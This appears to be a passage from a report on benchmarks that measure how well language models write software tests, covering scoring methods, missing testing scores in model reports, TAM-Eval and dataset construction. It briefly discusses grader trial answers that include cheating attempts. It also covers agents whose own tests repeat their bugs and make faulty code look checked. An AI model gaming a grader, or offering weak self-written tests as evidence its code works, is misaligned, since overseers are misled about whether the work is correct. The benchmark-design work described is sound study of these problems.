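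- **Fault detection** = faulty versions on which the suite fails / all faulty versions
- **False rejection** = correct versions on which the suite fails / all correct versions

A suite asserting that a 10 kg parcel costs 100 would score 100% on both, which shows that it is worthless. Ideally there are several correct versions, written in different ways. For example, if a function sorts customers by age, two customers of the same age may appear in either order. A test that requires one order passes on some correct versions and fails on others, so a single reference program might not reveal the problem.

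An expert rubric, like the one in SWE Atlas, can cover things that are hard to measure by running code, such as whether the tests include the cases that matter most to users. A high score is evidence that the tests meet the experts' criteria. Close agreement between graders shows that they apply the criteria consistently, but not that the scores predict how well the tests detect bugs.

Scores based on a rubric written by a model call for more caution. Pasternak and colleagues had the language model Kimi K3 list the important behaviours and edge cases of each project. The agents' suites covered 72% to 89% of these edge cases on average, compared with 46% for the developers' suites. But a behaviour counted as covered if matching text appeared in the tests, whether or not an assertion checked it. The list may also favour cases language models tend to think of, which would put the developers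 at a disadvantage.

### Which score for which purpose

The choice of score depends mainly on whether the code under test can be assumed correct. If it can, a mutation score is a reasonable way to compare models, and branch coverage is a substitute that takes less compute, as long as the models' figures aren't all close to 100%. If the code may contain bugs, the evaluator should count the bugs that the tests expose.

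Liang and colleagues advise reporting how many tests the model attempted, how many ran and how many the evaluator kept, whatever the main score is. Suppose one model writes 100 tests and another writes 20, and the evaluator keeps 15 from each. The two suites could have the same mutation score, even though the evaluator discarded 85 tests from the first model and only 5 from the second.

| Purpose | Main score | What to report beside it |
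|---|---|---|
| Compare models on regression tests for code believed correct | Mutation score over all mutants, averaged per function or file | Branch coverage, number of tests and cost |
| Make the same comparison cheaply | Branch coverage, averaged the same way | Whether tests with wrong assertions count, and real bugs detected on a small sample |
| Find bugs already in the code | Real bugs detected when the model sees the buggy version | False rejections, number of attempts and how the bugs were chosen |
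| Find out whether a new prompt or tool helps one model | Real bugs detected on the same functions before and after | Mutation score on mutants that the tool didn't use as feedback |
| Find the weak spots in a suite | Results for each kind of input and each construct | How many cases the analysis couldn't resolve |
| Decide whether tests are fit to add to a project | Expert rubric | Share of tests that pass on stubs, and who or what did the grading |
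| Estimate how much output will be wasted | Compile and pass rates | Number of placeholders and other empty tests |

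## Testing abilities that go unmeasured

AI companies rarely publish a testing score for a new coding model. Most of the scores they publish come from tasks in which people wrote the tests and the model only has to write code that passes them. Some testing jobs, such as testing an application through its screens, have too few datasets. Ordinary test writing now has plenty of data, at least for Python, but no benchmark for it has become a standard that the largest companies report. Readers have to guess at a model's testing ability from its coding scores, which are weak evidence of it.

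### Five agent benchmarks without a testing task

In *SWE-Compass*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2025) sorted 2,480 tasks by type from five benchmarks for coding agents: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench-Live, SWE-bench Multilingual, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-rebench. Python was used in 71.7% of the tasks. They classed every task as bug fixing, and none asked the agent to write tests.

The figure of 100% is probably too high, because another table in the same paper lists four types of task for SWE-bench Pro, and issues also include feature requests, as in Ahmed and Shinnar's Java data. But testing tasks are missing however the issues are labeled. In benchmarks of this kind, the model writes a patch that is graded with the developers' tests, so the score measures code writing whether the task is a bug fix or a new feature.

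The choice of benchmarks also shaped the result, because all five are variants of SWE-bench or follow its method. The audit left out SWT-Bench and TestGenEval, though both were public by then. It therefore shows what the best-known agent benchmarks measure, but it isn't evidence that no test-writing data exist.

Developers ask for tests. Xu and colleagues had a language model label coding discussions from GitHub and Stack Overflow to decide what their benchmark should contain, and test generation emerged as one of eight main kinds of task. The benchmark has 2,000 tasks across all eight. For test generation, they chose pull requests in which developers had added more than five test functions, and they ask the agent to write tests for the same change. The score is line coverage, so even this benchmark measures how much code the tests run, not whether they would catch a bug.

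### What the model reports include

The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* covers 14 benchmarks, including ones for robotics and protein design. Two are for coding, FrontierCode 2.0 (on which the model scored 49.1%) and FrontierSWE v2 (69.9%), but none is for writing tests. Anthropic says the model "tests its own work as it goes", but the table doesn't show how well it does this. The closest entry is CVE Rediscovery, which, judging by its name, measures whether a model can rediscover known security flaws.

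OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, has six rows of coding scores. They cover command-line work, long programming tasks, two versions of FrontierCode, database migration and a combined index. Again, none measures test writing. An executive at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, says in a testimonial that Astra improved testing in Devin, but gives no number.

Anthropic's table also includes Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, with 41.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 and 61.2% on FrontierSWE v2. The table shows which results Anthropic compares with its rivals', and Google may publish others. Some smaller developers do report a testing score, including MiniMax and Mistral AI, which have both reported results on SWT-Bench.

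A lack of data can't fully explain why the larger companies leave test writing out. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes a ranking that averages three benchmarks, one of which is the part of SWE Atlas made up of questions about a project's code. Every version of the index since May 2026 has included this part but not the Test Writing part, which is also available. Artificial Analysis gives no reason for the omission. The work of running an agent's output can't be the whole reason, because another component, Terminal-Bench 4.1, also requires it.

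One of OpenAI's six coding rows is an earlier version of this index, so a benchmark missing from the index doesn't affect that row either.

### Tests inside a coding score

Both companies do report one benchmark that evaluates the tests an agent writes. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes it as measuring whether a project's maintainers would accept a change, and lists test quality among the criteria. According to AI Beat (2026), one check is whether the agent's tests fail on broken code.

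The published score doesn't show how a model did on that check. In Artificial Analysis's implementation of FrontierCode 2.0, an attempt that fails any "blocking" check scores zero, and any other attempt scores between 70% and 100%. Weak tests could therefore reduce an attempt's score to zero if the relevant check is blocking, or by at most 30 points if it isn't. Two models with the same average could differ greatly in how well they write tests, and outsiders can't measure that skill separately because the 132 tasks are private.

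OpenAI also ran FrontierCode with an instruction to "avoid creating excessive test files" and to put tests in existing files where possible. OpenAI says the text resembles part of the instructions Astra gets in Codex, and that it didn't optimise the prompt for the benchmark. The instruction is sensible, since maintainers dislike clutter, but it is another reason not to treat the result as a testing score.

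A benchmark can grade the tests an agent writes separately from the rest of its work. In *Research Update* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, graders judged by hand whether agents' changes were ready to merge. They recorded inadequate test coverage separately from faulty code, poor documentation and untidy formatting. A benchmark such as FrontierCode could publish its results in the same way without adding any tasks.

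### Screens, assertions and flaky tests

For several other testing jobs, the main problem is that there are too few datasets. The survey by Hu and colleagues lists at most two for each of the four jobs below, and each dataset described here measures only a narrow part of the job.

Themis collects real crashes in Android apps so that researchers can compare tools that test apps by tapping and typing on the screen. QTypist is about the text such a tool must enter to get past a form, such as a plausible address. Neither shows whether a model would notice an app displaying the wrong price, because that error doesn't crash the app or make it refuse the input.

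**Writing assertions.** In ATLAS, a model has to fill in the assertion removed from a Java test. Scoring the answer by comparing it with the developer's text is easy, but it can reject a correct answer. For example, `assert price(10) == 5` and `assert 5 == price(10)` check the same thing, but their text doesn't match.

**Flaky tests.** IDoFT is a collection of known flaky tests, and FlakeFlagger predicts which tests are flaky. A team would also want to know whether a model can repair a flaky test or avoid writing one. Other benchmarks won't measure this incidentally, because their builders usually remove flaky tests to keep scores stable.

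TaRBench, a benchmark for repairing tests, contains Java tests that stopped working when the code changed, together with the developers' repairs. Until recently, few other benchmarks covered the everyday work of maintaining a test suite.

### Keeping a test suite up to date

Suppose the carrier raises its limit for the lower price from 10 kg to 12 kg. A test that an 11 kg parcel costs 8 will now fail, and somebody has to correct it. *TAM-Eval* is a benchmark for this kind of upkeep, with 1,539 tasks from 192 projects in Python, Java and Go. It has three types of task:

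- **Creation.** The researchers empty a test file, remove some of its tests, or choose one that already leaves part of the code uncovered.
- **Repair.** They damage a working test file. About 47% of these tasks have a fault that stops the tests from running, such as a missing import, and 31% have lost their assertions. Most of the rest contain tests that run but add little coverage.
- **Updating.** They restore an older version of the test file and leave the code as it is now. They keep the task only if the old tests fail, or if coverage or the mutation score drops by at least 5%.

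The model receives the code and the test file and must rewrite the whole test file to make it more effective. The prompt is the same for every task, so the model must identify what is wrong on its own. If its answer fails, it receives the error and can try again, up to three attempts in total.

Since most tasks start with some working tests, the main scores are gains in coverage and mutation score, in percentage points:

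| Model | Pass rate | Coverage gain | Mutation gain | Go | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.4% | 20.8 | 11.7 | 28.1 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.8% | 16.3 | 8.5 | 21.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 18.6% | 8.6 | 4.8 | 12.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Devstral-Small | 11.0% | 4.8 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10.3% | 5.8 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.9% | 4.8 | 2.6 | 6.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

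(The last three columns give the mutation gain for each language.)

The overall mutation gain is misleading because nearly all of it comes from Go. Go tasks make up 39% of the benchmark but account for about 94% of GPT-5's gain. In Python and Java, the best models barely improved the tests' ability to detect mutants.

The researchers suggest that Go's concise syntax and strict typing suit language models. This fits poorly with Multi-SWT-Bench, where models did better on Python than on Go. Room for improvement doesn't explain Go's better results either, since the Java files started with a lower average mutation score (27.5%) than the Go files (43.2%). Each language also has its own mutation tool, so a point in Go may not be equivalent to a point in Java, and the scores are best compared within one language.

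Models did better at creating and repairing tests than at updating them. Within the creation tasks, they gained most when they started from an empty file, partly because any working test improves on zero. When they had to add to existing tests, the new tests often passed but hardly increased coverage. Jain and colleagues found the same in TestGenEval's completion task.

For most models, over 60% of the invalid answers failed when the tests ran, while syntax errors were rare. The models also tended to fail on the same files. All six models date from 2025. A coding agent that can run its tests more than three times would probably do much better.

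A more lasting weakness of TAM-Eval is that it grades tests against the current code and assumes that code is right. If the carrier never changed its limit and somebody typed 12 by mistake, the test at 11 kg would correctly fail, but a model that changed the expected price from 8 to 5 would still earn credit for a repair. Deciding whether the test or the code is out of date is the hardest part of maintaining tests, and TAM-Eval doesn't measure it. A better benchmark would include some failing tests that the model should leave unchanged.

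The files are also easier to test than most. They come only from projects that built automatically and had test suites that finished within 30 seconds, and none of them import non-standard packages. The average code file has 120 lines.

### C++ and other languages

XRepoTest has made it possible to score test writing in Rust and Go, and TAM-Eval adds 602 Go tasks. For C++, TAM-Eval cites CPP-UT-Bench, which has 2,653 pairs of code and unit tests from 14 open-source projects. Multi-SWT-Bench also includes C++ tasks, which involve reproducing reported bugs. Benchmarks for C# and Kotlin are still scarce. SWE-Compass includes both languages but names coverage tools only for Python, JavaScript and TypeScript.

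The bigger gap in C and C++ concerns bugs that produce a wrong result without a crash. Much of the automated testing in these languages relies on fuzzing, which detects little except crashes and hangs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs*, therefore built LISA-Bench by putting old bugs that don't cause crashes back into C and C++ libraries. They call it the first benchmark for tools that detect such bugs, which can be true only for C and C++, because Defects4J has included such bugs in Java since 2014.

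Yang and colleagues also try to avoid the difficulty of predicting an exact result. Their tool, LISA, instead prompts the model for invariants, which are conditions that must hold whatever the result is. For the parcel function, one invariant is that a heavier parcel never costs less than a lighter one.

A model is less likely to get such a condition wrong than an exact price, but a weaker condition catches fewer bugs. The parcel function with `<` in place of `<=` satisfies this invariant, so the bug would go undetected. Of the bugs that the researchers reintroduced, LISA found nine more than CITYWALK, an earlier tool based on a language model. A developer still has to confirm that LISA's findings are real bugs.

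### Can a coding score stand in?

The shortage of testing benchmarks might not matter much if models that are good at coding are also good at testing, and there is some evidence that they are. Ten of the models in SWE-Compass used the same agent software, SWE-agent, and their scores for bug fixing and test generation have a correlation of 0.85. In the ULT experiments, models that wrote better code also usually wrote more correct tests.

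The correlation in SWE-Compass depends heavily on two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Coder-480B, which led on both tasks. Among the other eight models, it falls to 0.39. Even with all ten, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.49 to 0.96. A coding score can therefore distinguish a very strong model from a weak one, but it is much less useful for choosing between models of similar strength, as most evaluators must.

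Individual results show how far the two skills can diverge:

| Model | Agent software | Bug fixing | Test generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | SWE-agent | 12.7% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | SWE-agent | 12.2% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | SWE-agent | 12.4% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Claude Code | 12.2% | 21.8% |

All four rows have almost the same bug-fixing score. The last two rows show the same model with different agent software. Its test-generation score doubled with the change of software, while its bug-fixing score hardly changed. Someone who looked only at bug fixing would have concluded that the software made no difference.

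SWE Atlas also shows that models with similar test-writing scores can score very differently on refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. In the evaluation by Scale Labs, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro both completed about 30% of the test-writing tasks with the same agent software. On refactoring, Gemini 3 Flash scored 10% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 34%.

A correlation between coding and testing scores also doesn't show whether the tests are good enough. If every model wrote tests half as good as its code, the two scores would correlate perfectly, but all the tests would still be poor. The TestSuiteBench results come close to showing this, since the agents' programs passed most of the reference tests but their test suites missed many of the mutants.

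A coding score is therefore a reasonable first filter, but anyone who needs to know whether a model's tests catch bugs has to measure that directly.

### Do companies train for what gets scored?

Many people infer from published benchmarks and model reports that developers train their models towards the scores they publish, so that unscored abilities fall behind. Scale Labs makes a version of this argument when it warns that too much focus on fixing issues could produce agents that are good "patchers" but poor engineers. It offers no evidence about how any company trains its models.

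MiniMax provides the most direct evidence. It trained M2.1 on test-writing tasks, and the model scored more than twice as high on SWT-Bench as its predecessor but only slightly higher on bug fixing. So training aimed at test writing can improve it quickly, and a company that trained only for bug fixing might miss most of that improvement. MiniMax is also one of the few developers that publish a testing score, which fits the inference. But it is unclear whether the company trained for the score or wanted a better tester and published the result because it was good.

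TAM-Eval is also a small example of a testing benchmark contributing to training. Researchers used it to validate reward models, which grade a model's output during training. Some of them had helped build TAM-Eval, so this is weak evidence about what other developers do.

Claude Opus, however, got better at writing tests with every release that Scale Labs evaluated, from Opus 4.1 in August 2025 to Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Scale Labs ran each version on 30 tasks from each part of SWE Atlas, and the models also improved with every release at refactoring and at answering questions about code. Scale Labs did not publish its paper until May 2026, so the gains are unlikely to come from efforts to score well on this benchmark. Anthropic may have trained its models to write tests without publishing a score for it, or general improvements in the models may have made them better at writing tests.

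An ability can evidently improve without appearing in a model report. It may improve faster if companies report it, and the MiniMax result makes this more plausible, but nobody has tested it.

### When a model checks its own code

The missing scores matter most when a model writes both the program and its tests. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can work for days on loosely defined engineering problems, coordinating hundreds of other agents. People can't easily read all the resulting code line by line, so the agents' own tests become a large part of the evidence that the code works.

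Those tests can repeat the mistakes in the code, like the test requiring a 10 kg parcel to cost 8. A reviewer who sees such a test pass may think somebody checked the price.

To study why agents fail, Xu and colleagues took 600 failed attempts from each of three models and had Claude Sonnet 4 choose one main cause for each attempt. They warned it that an agent may have written tests that passed and still be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 chose inadequate testing for 20.8% of its own failed attempts. This figure is rough because the category is broad and the model was judging its own work, but it suggests that poor testing is a common reason agents submit faulty code. A score for the finished code can't show how often that happens.

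## Building a missing dataset

Building a missing testing dataset is possible but takes a lot of labour. Most of the work goes into making old software run and proving that each recorded bug is real, which helps explain why some kinds of testing have so few datasets. Less laborious methods have eased the shortage, but most of them also make it harder to tell what a high score means, so valid datasets can remain scarce even as the total number grows.

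### Choosing the ability and the projects

A dataset builder must first decide which ability to measure, because that determines what data to collect. In *Benchmarking Automated GUI Testing for Android against Real-World Bugs*, Su, Wang and Su began work on Themis, their collection of Android crashes, by interviewing eight senior testers and managers at five companies, including Google and Tencent. All eight said their teams prioritize bugs that break major features or affect many users. The researchers therefore collected only bugs that seemed serious from the developers' labels or the discussion. Their sample was small and came from their own networks, but few builders ask testers what a score should reflect.

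The next step is to find suitable projects, and many are unsuitable for practical reasons. For PROBE, Paina and colleagues accepted only projects that were in active development, had at most 200,000 lines of code and a permissive licence, and didn't need the internet, special hardware or outside services. These rules make results repeatable, but they exclude much commercial software, such as an online shop that depends on a payment service.

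The licence matters because a runnable environment contains a copy of the whole project. If the licence doesn't allow redistribution, the builder can publish only instructions for downloading the code, which stop working if the project disappears. Private code is even harder to use. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) had professional engineers write 100 coding tasks and barred them from using code that belonged to an employer or client.

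### Making old versions run

A recorded bug is useful only if the version that contains it still runs. Old versions often depend on other software that has changed or vanished, and Themis lost most of its candidates at this stage:

| Stage | What was left |
|---|---|
| Open-source Android apps on GitHub | 1,829 apps |
| Apps with an issue that looked serious | 409 apps |
| Crash reports since 2017 with clear steps to follow | 228 reports from 51 apps |
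| Crashes that the researchers could reproduce and use | 52 bugs from 20 apps |

The fall from 1,829 to 52 overstates the loss, because the first number counts apps and the last counts bugs. The labor-intensive step started with 228 reports and kept 23% of them. Su and colleagues dropped a report if they couldn't understand it, couldn't find or build the faulty version, or couldn't make the app crash on Android 7.1. Some apps relied on servers that had shut down. Others needed a second person or device, or content that a testing tool couldn't create on its own.

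Checking one report usually took one to four hours, with no guarantee of success, and the whole step took nearly two person-months. At 160 working hours a month, that is about six hours per usable bug.

The losses also bias the data. Bugs that depend on timing or on a particular phone are hard to reproduce, so they tend to drop out of the dataset, although users still run into them.

### Obtaining and confirming the answers

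Once the project runs, the builder needs code known to be right or wrong. For a real bug, this usually means the versions just before and after the developers' fix. A fail-to-pass test, which fails on the earlier version and passes on the later one, then confirms that the two differ in the way the bug report describes.

Developers don't always supply such a test. *AgentBug-Smith* (Cheng, Rahardja and colleagues, 2026) collected bugs in the software that surrounds a language model and turns it into an agent. The developers' fix included a test for only 47% of the issues. Dropping the rest would roughly halve the dataset and favour bugs that developers found easy to test, but keeping them requires someone to write the missing tests.

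The new test must also fail for the right reason. If the reported bug is that a 10 kg parcel costs 8, a test that fails because of a missing file doesn't confirm the bug, even if the fix happens to add that file. Someone therefore also has to read the failure and compare it with the bug report. An earlier team spent 150 hours building a set of 43 reproducible bugs in agent software by hand, about three and a half hours per bug.

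### Flaky tests and harmless mutants

A test that passes or fails at random can make a bug look confirmed when it isn't. Suppose a test of the parcel function fails half the time, whatever the code does. The chance that it fails on the buggy version and passes on the fixed one is 25%. If the builder runs it three times on each version and requires it to fail every time on the buggy one and pass every time on the fixed one, the chance falls to about 1.6%.

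Rarer failures take far more runs to catch. For *FlakeFlagger*, Alshammari, Morris and colleagues ran the test suites of 24 Java projects 10,000 times each, using more than five years of computing time. They found 811 flaky tests among 22,245. They estimated that 10 runs would have revealed only 26% of these, 100 runs 45% and 1,000 runs 67%. Even 10,000 runs missed some, revealing only 28 of the 70 flaky tests that another group had reported in the same versions of these projects.

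A benchmark builder needs far fewer runs. A few dozen are enough for most purposes, because a test that fails once in 1,000 runs will rarely change a score. Alshammari and colleagues also trained a program to predict which tests are flaky, so a builder can use most of the reruns on those. The program raised 380 false alarms, compared with 4,674 for an earlier predictor.

Dataset builders also need to remove mutants that behave exactly like the original. No program can recognise every such mutant, so builders often keep only the mutants that at least one reference test kills, as Egashira and colleagues did for TestSuiteBench.

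Weak reference tests can cause the filter to discard real bugs. If the parcel function's reference tests used only 3 kg and 20 kg, the filter would discard the mutant that changes "at most 10" to "less than 10", which is the programmer's actual bug. A builder should read a sample of the discarded mutants before trusting the filter.

### Testing the grader

The grader is itself a program and can have bugs. ExpertCrowd-SWE has a good method for finding them. Each task's grader must give full marks to the author's solution and zero to both the untouched code and a change that only adds a comment. Many tasks also come with trial answers that the grader must judge correctly. These include valid alternative solutions for 35 tasks and attempts to cheat for 30 tasks.

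The same method would work for a testing benchmark, with tests as the trial answers. For the parcel bug they might be:

| Trial answer | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| 10 kg costs 5 | success |
| The same check in a different style | success |
| No new test | failure |
| An assertion that true is true | failure |
| Ten tests, one for each price from 1 to 10 | failure |
| A test at −1 kg, which the developers' fix also happened to change | failure |

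The usual fail-to-pass rule would get the last one wrong. The builder could solve this by making a second fixed version that corrects only the price at 10 kg.

A trial evaluation can take more resources than building the dataset. Su and colleagues ran seven testing tools on each of the 52 bugs, five times each for six hours. This took 10,920 processor hours, or about 28 days on a machine that could run 16 simulated phones at once. The repeats were necessary because the tools behave partly at random. Ape, which found the most bugs, found six of its 24 in only one of the five runs. The trial also showed that the benchmark was hard enough to be useful, since 18 of the bugs were not found by any tool.

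### Reusing other benchmarks and generating mutants

The easiest way to build a dataset is to convert an existing one that already runs. Egashira and colleagues started from 200 programs in ProgramBench, a benchmark for writing whole applications, and ended with 165. They still had to make manual repairs in 34 cases.

Reusing a benchmark also carries over its mistakes, and there can be many. Vrdoljak and colleagues describe two audits by OpenAI in 2026. The first found serious problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on that benchmark. The second estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, were broken.

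These figures don't apply directly to benchmarks such as SWT-Bench. Overly strict developers' tests do less harm there because they aren't used to grade the answer, but vague descriptions do just as much, since the model can't tell what to test. Anyone who converts a bug-fixing benchmark into one for testing should check the descriptions again, even if the original builders already did.

Generating mutants avoids the search for old bugs and gives the builder a complete list of the faults. But good mutants take work to produce. In TestSuiteBench, only 32.4% of the first batch failed the intended test and no other. Picking the best candidates and having an agent refine them raised this to 73.0%. Mutants also don't provide direct evidence about real bugs, so a mutant dataset needs at least a small set of real bugs to check its scores against.

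### Letting agents do the work

AgentBug-Smith automates nearly the whole procedure. One part searches GitHub for suitable projects and issues. Another reads each project's configuration files, builds an environment and checks it by running a sample of the existing tests. A third writes a test for the reported bug and revises it until it fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code. If revising the test doesn't help, the system can also change the environment.

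Cheng and colleagues tried it on 225 issues with three inexpensive models:

| Model | Environments built | Bugs reproduced | Cost per issue | Cost per reproduced bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 84 | 45 | $0.56 | $2.80 |
| Kimi-k2.5 | 53 | 46 | $0.91 | $4.45 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 93 | 63 | $2.44 | $8.71 |

(The last column divides the total cost by the number of bugs reproduced.)

Even the most expensive option costs less than $9 per bug, while doing the work by hand takes a skilled person several hours. The environment was still the main obstacle, and 132 of the 225 issues failed at that step with DeepSeek-v3.2. Newer models would probably do better, since GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2 both date from 2025.

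The three models together reproduced 75 different bugs, and the researchers judged 74 of them valid after checking by hand.

However, the dataset leaves out every bug that the agents failed to reproduce even with access to the developers' fix. A benchmark made this way contains mostly bugs that are easy for a language model to reproduce, so it would overstate how well models reproduce bugs in general. A builder can reduce this bias by having a person try to reproduce a random sample of the omitted bugs and adding to the dataset any that the person reproduces.

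The generated tests are also too weak to grade bug fixes. The coding agent mini-SWE-agent wrote fixes that passed the tests for 19.5% of the bugs, but when the researchers read the fixes, they judged only 9.0% equivalent to the developers' fix. This matters less for a testing benchmark, which depends more on the buggy and fixed versions than on the test that confirmed them.

### Repairing the benchmarks that exist

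Before building a dataset, it is worth checking whether an existing one would do. *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering* (Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues, 2025), from Delft University of Technology, catalogues 273 benchmarks and introduces BenchScout, a search tool for them. The 22 people who tried BenchScout rated its ease of use at 4.5 out of 5. However, the paper marks 218 of the benchmarks as poorly maintained or low in data quality, a broad category that includes missing documentation.

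Their second contribution is BenchFrame, a procedure for repairing a flawed benchmark. One person reviews and corrects every task, and another checks the changes. They applied it to HumanEval, where one problem gives the median of −10, 4, 6, 1000, 10 and 20 as 15 instead of 8. The repair took more than 100 hours, plus 16 for the second check, although HumanEval has only 164 short problems.

On the repaired version, the average score of ten models fell from 70% to 39%. The researchers also made the problems harder, so correcting the errors may not account for the full 31-point drop.

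Koohestani and colleagues then had an agent do the repair for $5.28. Two reviewers compared its versions with the human ones and liked them slightly better on average. But the same ten models averaged 22% on the agent's version and 39% on the human one. The agent's tests may be harder, or some may be wrong. The automatic check can't show which, because it runs the agent's tests on the agent's own solution, and both can contain the same misunderstanding. A builder who uses an agent for the repair should still have a person work out some of the expected answers independently.

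### A proposal to share the work

Every team that builds a dataset from scratch repeats much of the same work. Rodriguez-Cardenas, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Towards Comprehensive Benchmarking Infrastructure for LLMs In Software Engineering* that building the dataset often takes 50–75% of the effort behind a paper. The estimate is rough but consistent with the hours reported for Themis and HumanEval.

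Their proposal, BEHELM, came out of a survey of existing benchmarks and a community workshop. They identified three main problems:

- Datasets contain code and text but leave out most of what surrounds them in a real project, such as build settings, change histories and code reviews.
- Scores concentrate on accuracy.
- Each group collects and cleans its data in its own way.

BEHELM would describe every evaluation by its task, its programming language, and the type and size of its input and output. It would then score a model on accuracy, efficiency, interpretability, bias, fairness and robustness. The project would also provide common tools for tracking where data came from, removing duplicates and detecting contamination.

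The common tools are the most promising part of BEHELM for software testing, because they would address both the work of building datasets and the lack of shared standards. The list of scores would help less, because "accuracy" could mean coverage, mutation score or bugs detected, and groups that chose different measures would still get results that can't be compared. BEHELM was only a plan when the paper appeared, so it couldn't yet save dataset builders any work.

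### Full or partial release

Su and colleagues published all of Themis, so anyone can rerun the crashes, check the data and add a new tool. Vrdoljak and colleagues kept 76 of their 100 tasks private to limit contamination and published the other 24 so outsiders can study how the tasks and graders work.

But partial release gives outsiders a much less precise test. If the 24 public tasks vary about as much as the full set of 100, scores on them have a margin of error about twice as wide. The published margins for the full set range from 3.3 to 5.5 points, so the margins for the public tasks alone would be roughly 7 to 11 points.

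Holding tasks back works for ExpertCrowd-SWE because its authors wrote new changes and never published the solutions. It would help much less for a dataset of bugs from public projects, whose fixes are already on GitHub. It is usually better to release such a dataset in full and add new bugs regularly. Cheng and colleagues do this, and have released 200 bugs so far, some of which users reported as recently as August 2026.

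Researchers may also release only part of a dataset at first. Koohestani and colleagues published half of their repaired HumanEval and promised to release the rest once a journal accepted the paper.

A published dataset will need upkeep, because users find mistakes and software that an environment downloads can disappear. Every correction should come with a new version number, since scores from before and after it may not be comparable.

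### A plan for 100 tasks

Suppose a small team wants to know how well models reproduce reported bugs in C#, a language with few testing benchmarks. The numbers in this plan are illustrative, but the losses are in line with those of real builds. The team starts with 1,000 issues that developers fixed in the past year, from 25 projects with permissive licences:

| Step | Tasks left | Typical reason for a loss |
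|---|---|---|
| Collect fixed issues | 1,000 | – |
| Read each report | 400 | It requests a feature, or is too vague to reproduce |
| Have an agent build the versions before and after the fix | 200 | A dependency or outside service no longer exists |
| Find or generate a fail-to-pass test | 130 | The agent can't trigger the bug |
| Run the test 20 times on each version | 120 | The result changes between runs |
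| Compare the test with the report | 100 | The test checks something else |

Reading the 1,000 reports takes 50 hours at three minutes each. Comparing 120 tests with their reports takes another 60 hours at half an hour each. The agent costs $1,000 for 400 issues if the price is $2.50 per issue. Reproducing those 400 bugs by hand would take about 560 hours at the Themis team's average pace.

The team then runs trial answers through the grader, as in the parcel example, and tries to reproduce by hand 20 of the bugs that the agent failed to reproduce. If a person can reproduce many of them, the dataset is too easy and the team should add those bugs. Because the fixes are already public, the team releases all the tasks and adds new ones every year.

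Now suppose a model reproduces 60 of the 100 bugs. The usual approximation for the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the success rate and *n* the number of tasks. With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 100, the margin is 9.6 percentage points, so the model's true success rate on bugs of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 370 tasks. With the same losses at each step, the team would have to start from 3,700 issues.

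The 9.6-point margin is slightly optimistic because the formula treats the tasks as independent. A model that handles one project's test files well will probably do well on that project's other bugs. With four tasks from each of 25 projects and a correlation of 0.2 between results in the same project, the margin grows to about 12 points. Using more projects with fewer bugs from each would reduce it, but every new project needs its own environment. The bugs in Themis are also clustered, with 16 of the 52 coming from two apps.

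Comparing two models task by task is more precise than comparing their separate margins of error. Suppose the first model reproduces 60 of 100 bugs and the second reproduces 50. Both succeed on 40, the first alone on 20 and the second alone on 10. The difference is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 10.6, so the data don't quite establish that the first model is better.

Running each model several times reduces the effect of luck in individual attempts, but it can't make up for having few tasks. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, where every model tried each task five times, the uncertainty from the choice of tasks was two to ten times as large as the uncertainty from variation between runs. The team should therefore spend any leftover money on adding more bugs to the dataset.

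The finished dataset could reliably distinguish a model that reproduces 80% of C# bugs from one that reproduces 50%, but not a model that reproduces 60% from one that reproduces 55%. Participants in the BEHELM workshop similarly considered benchmarks with around 200 examples good enough to reveal major failures but too small for fine comparisons.
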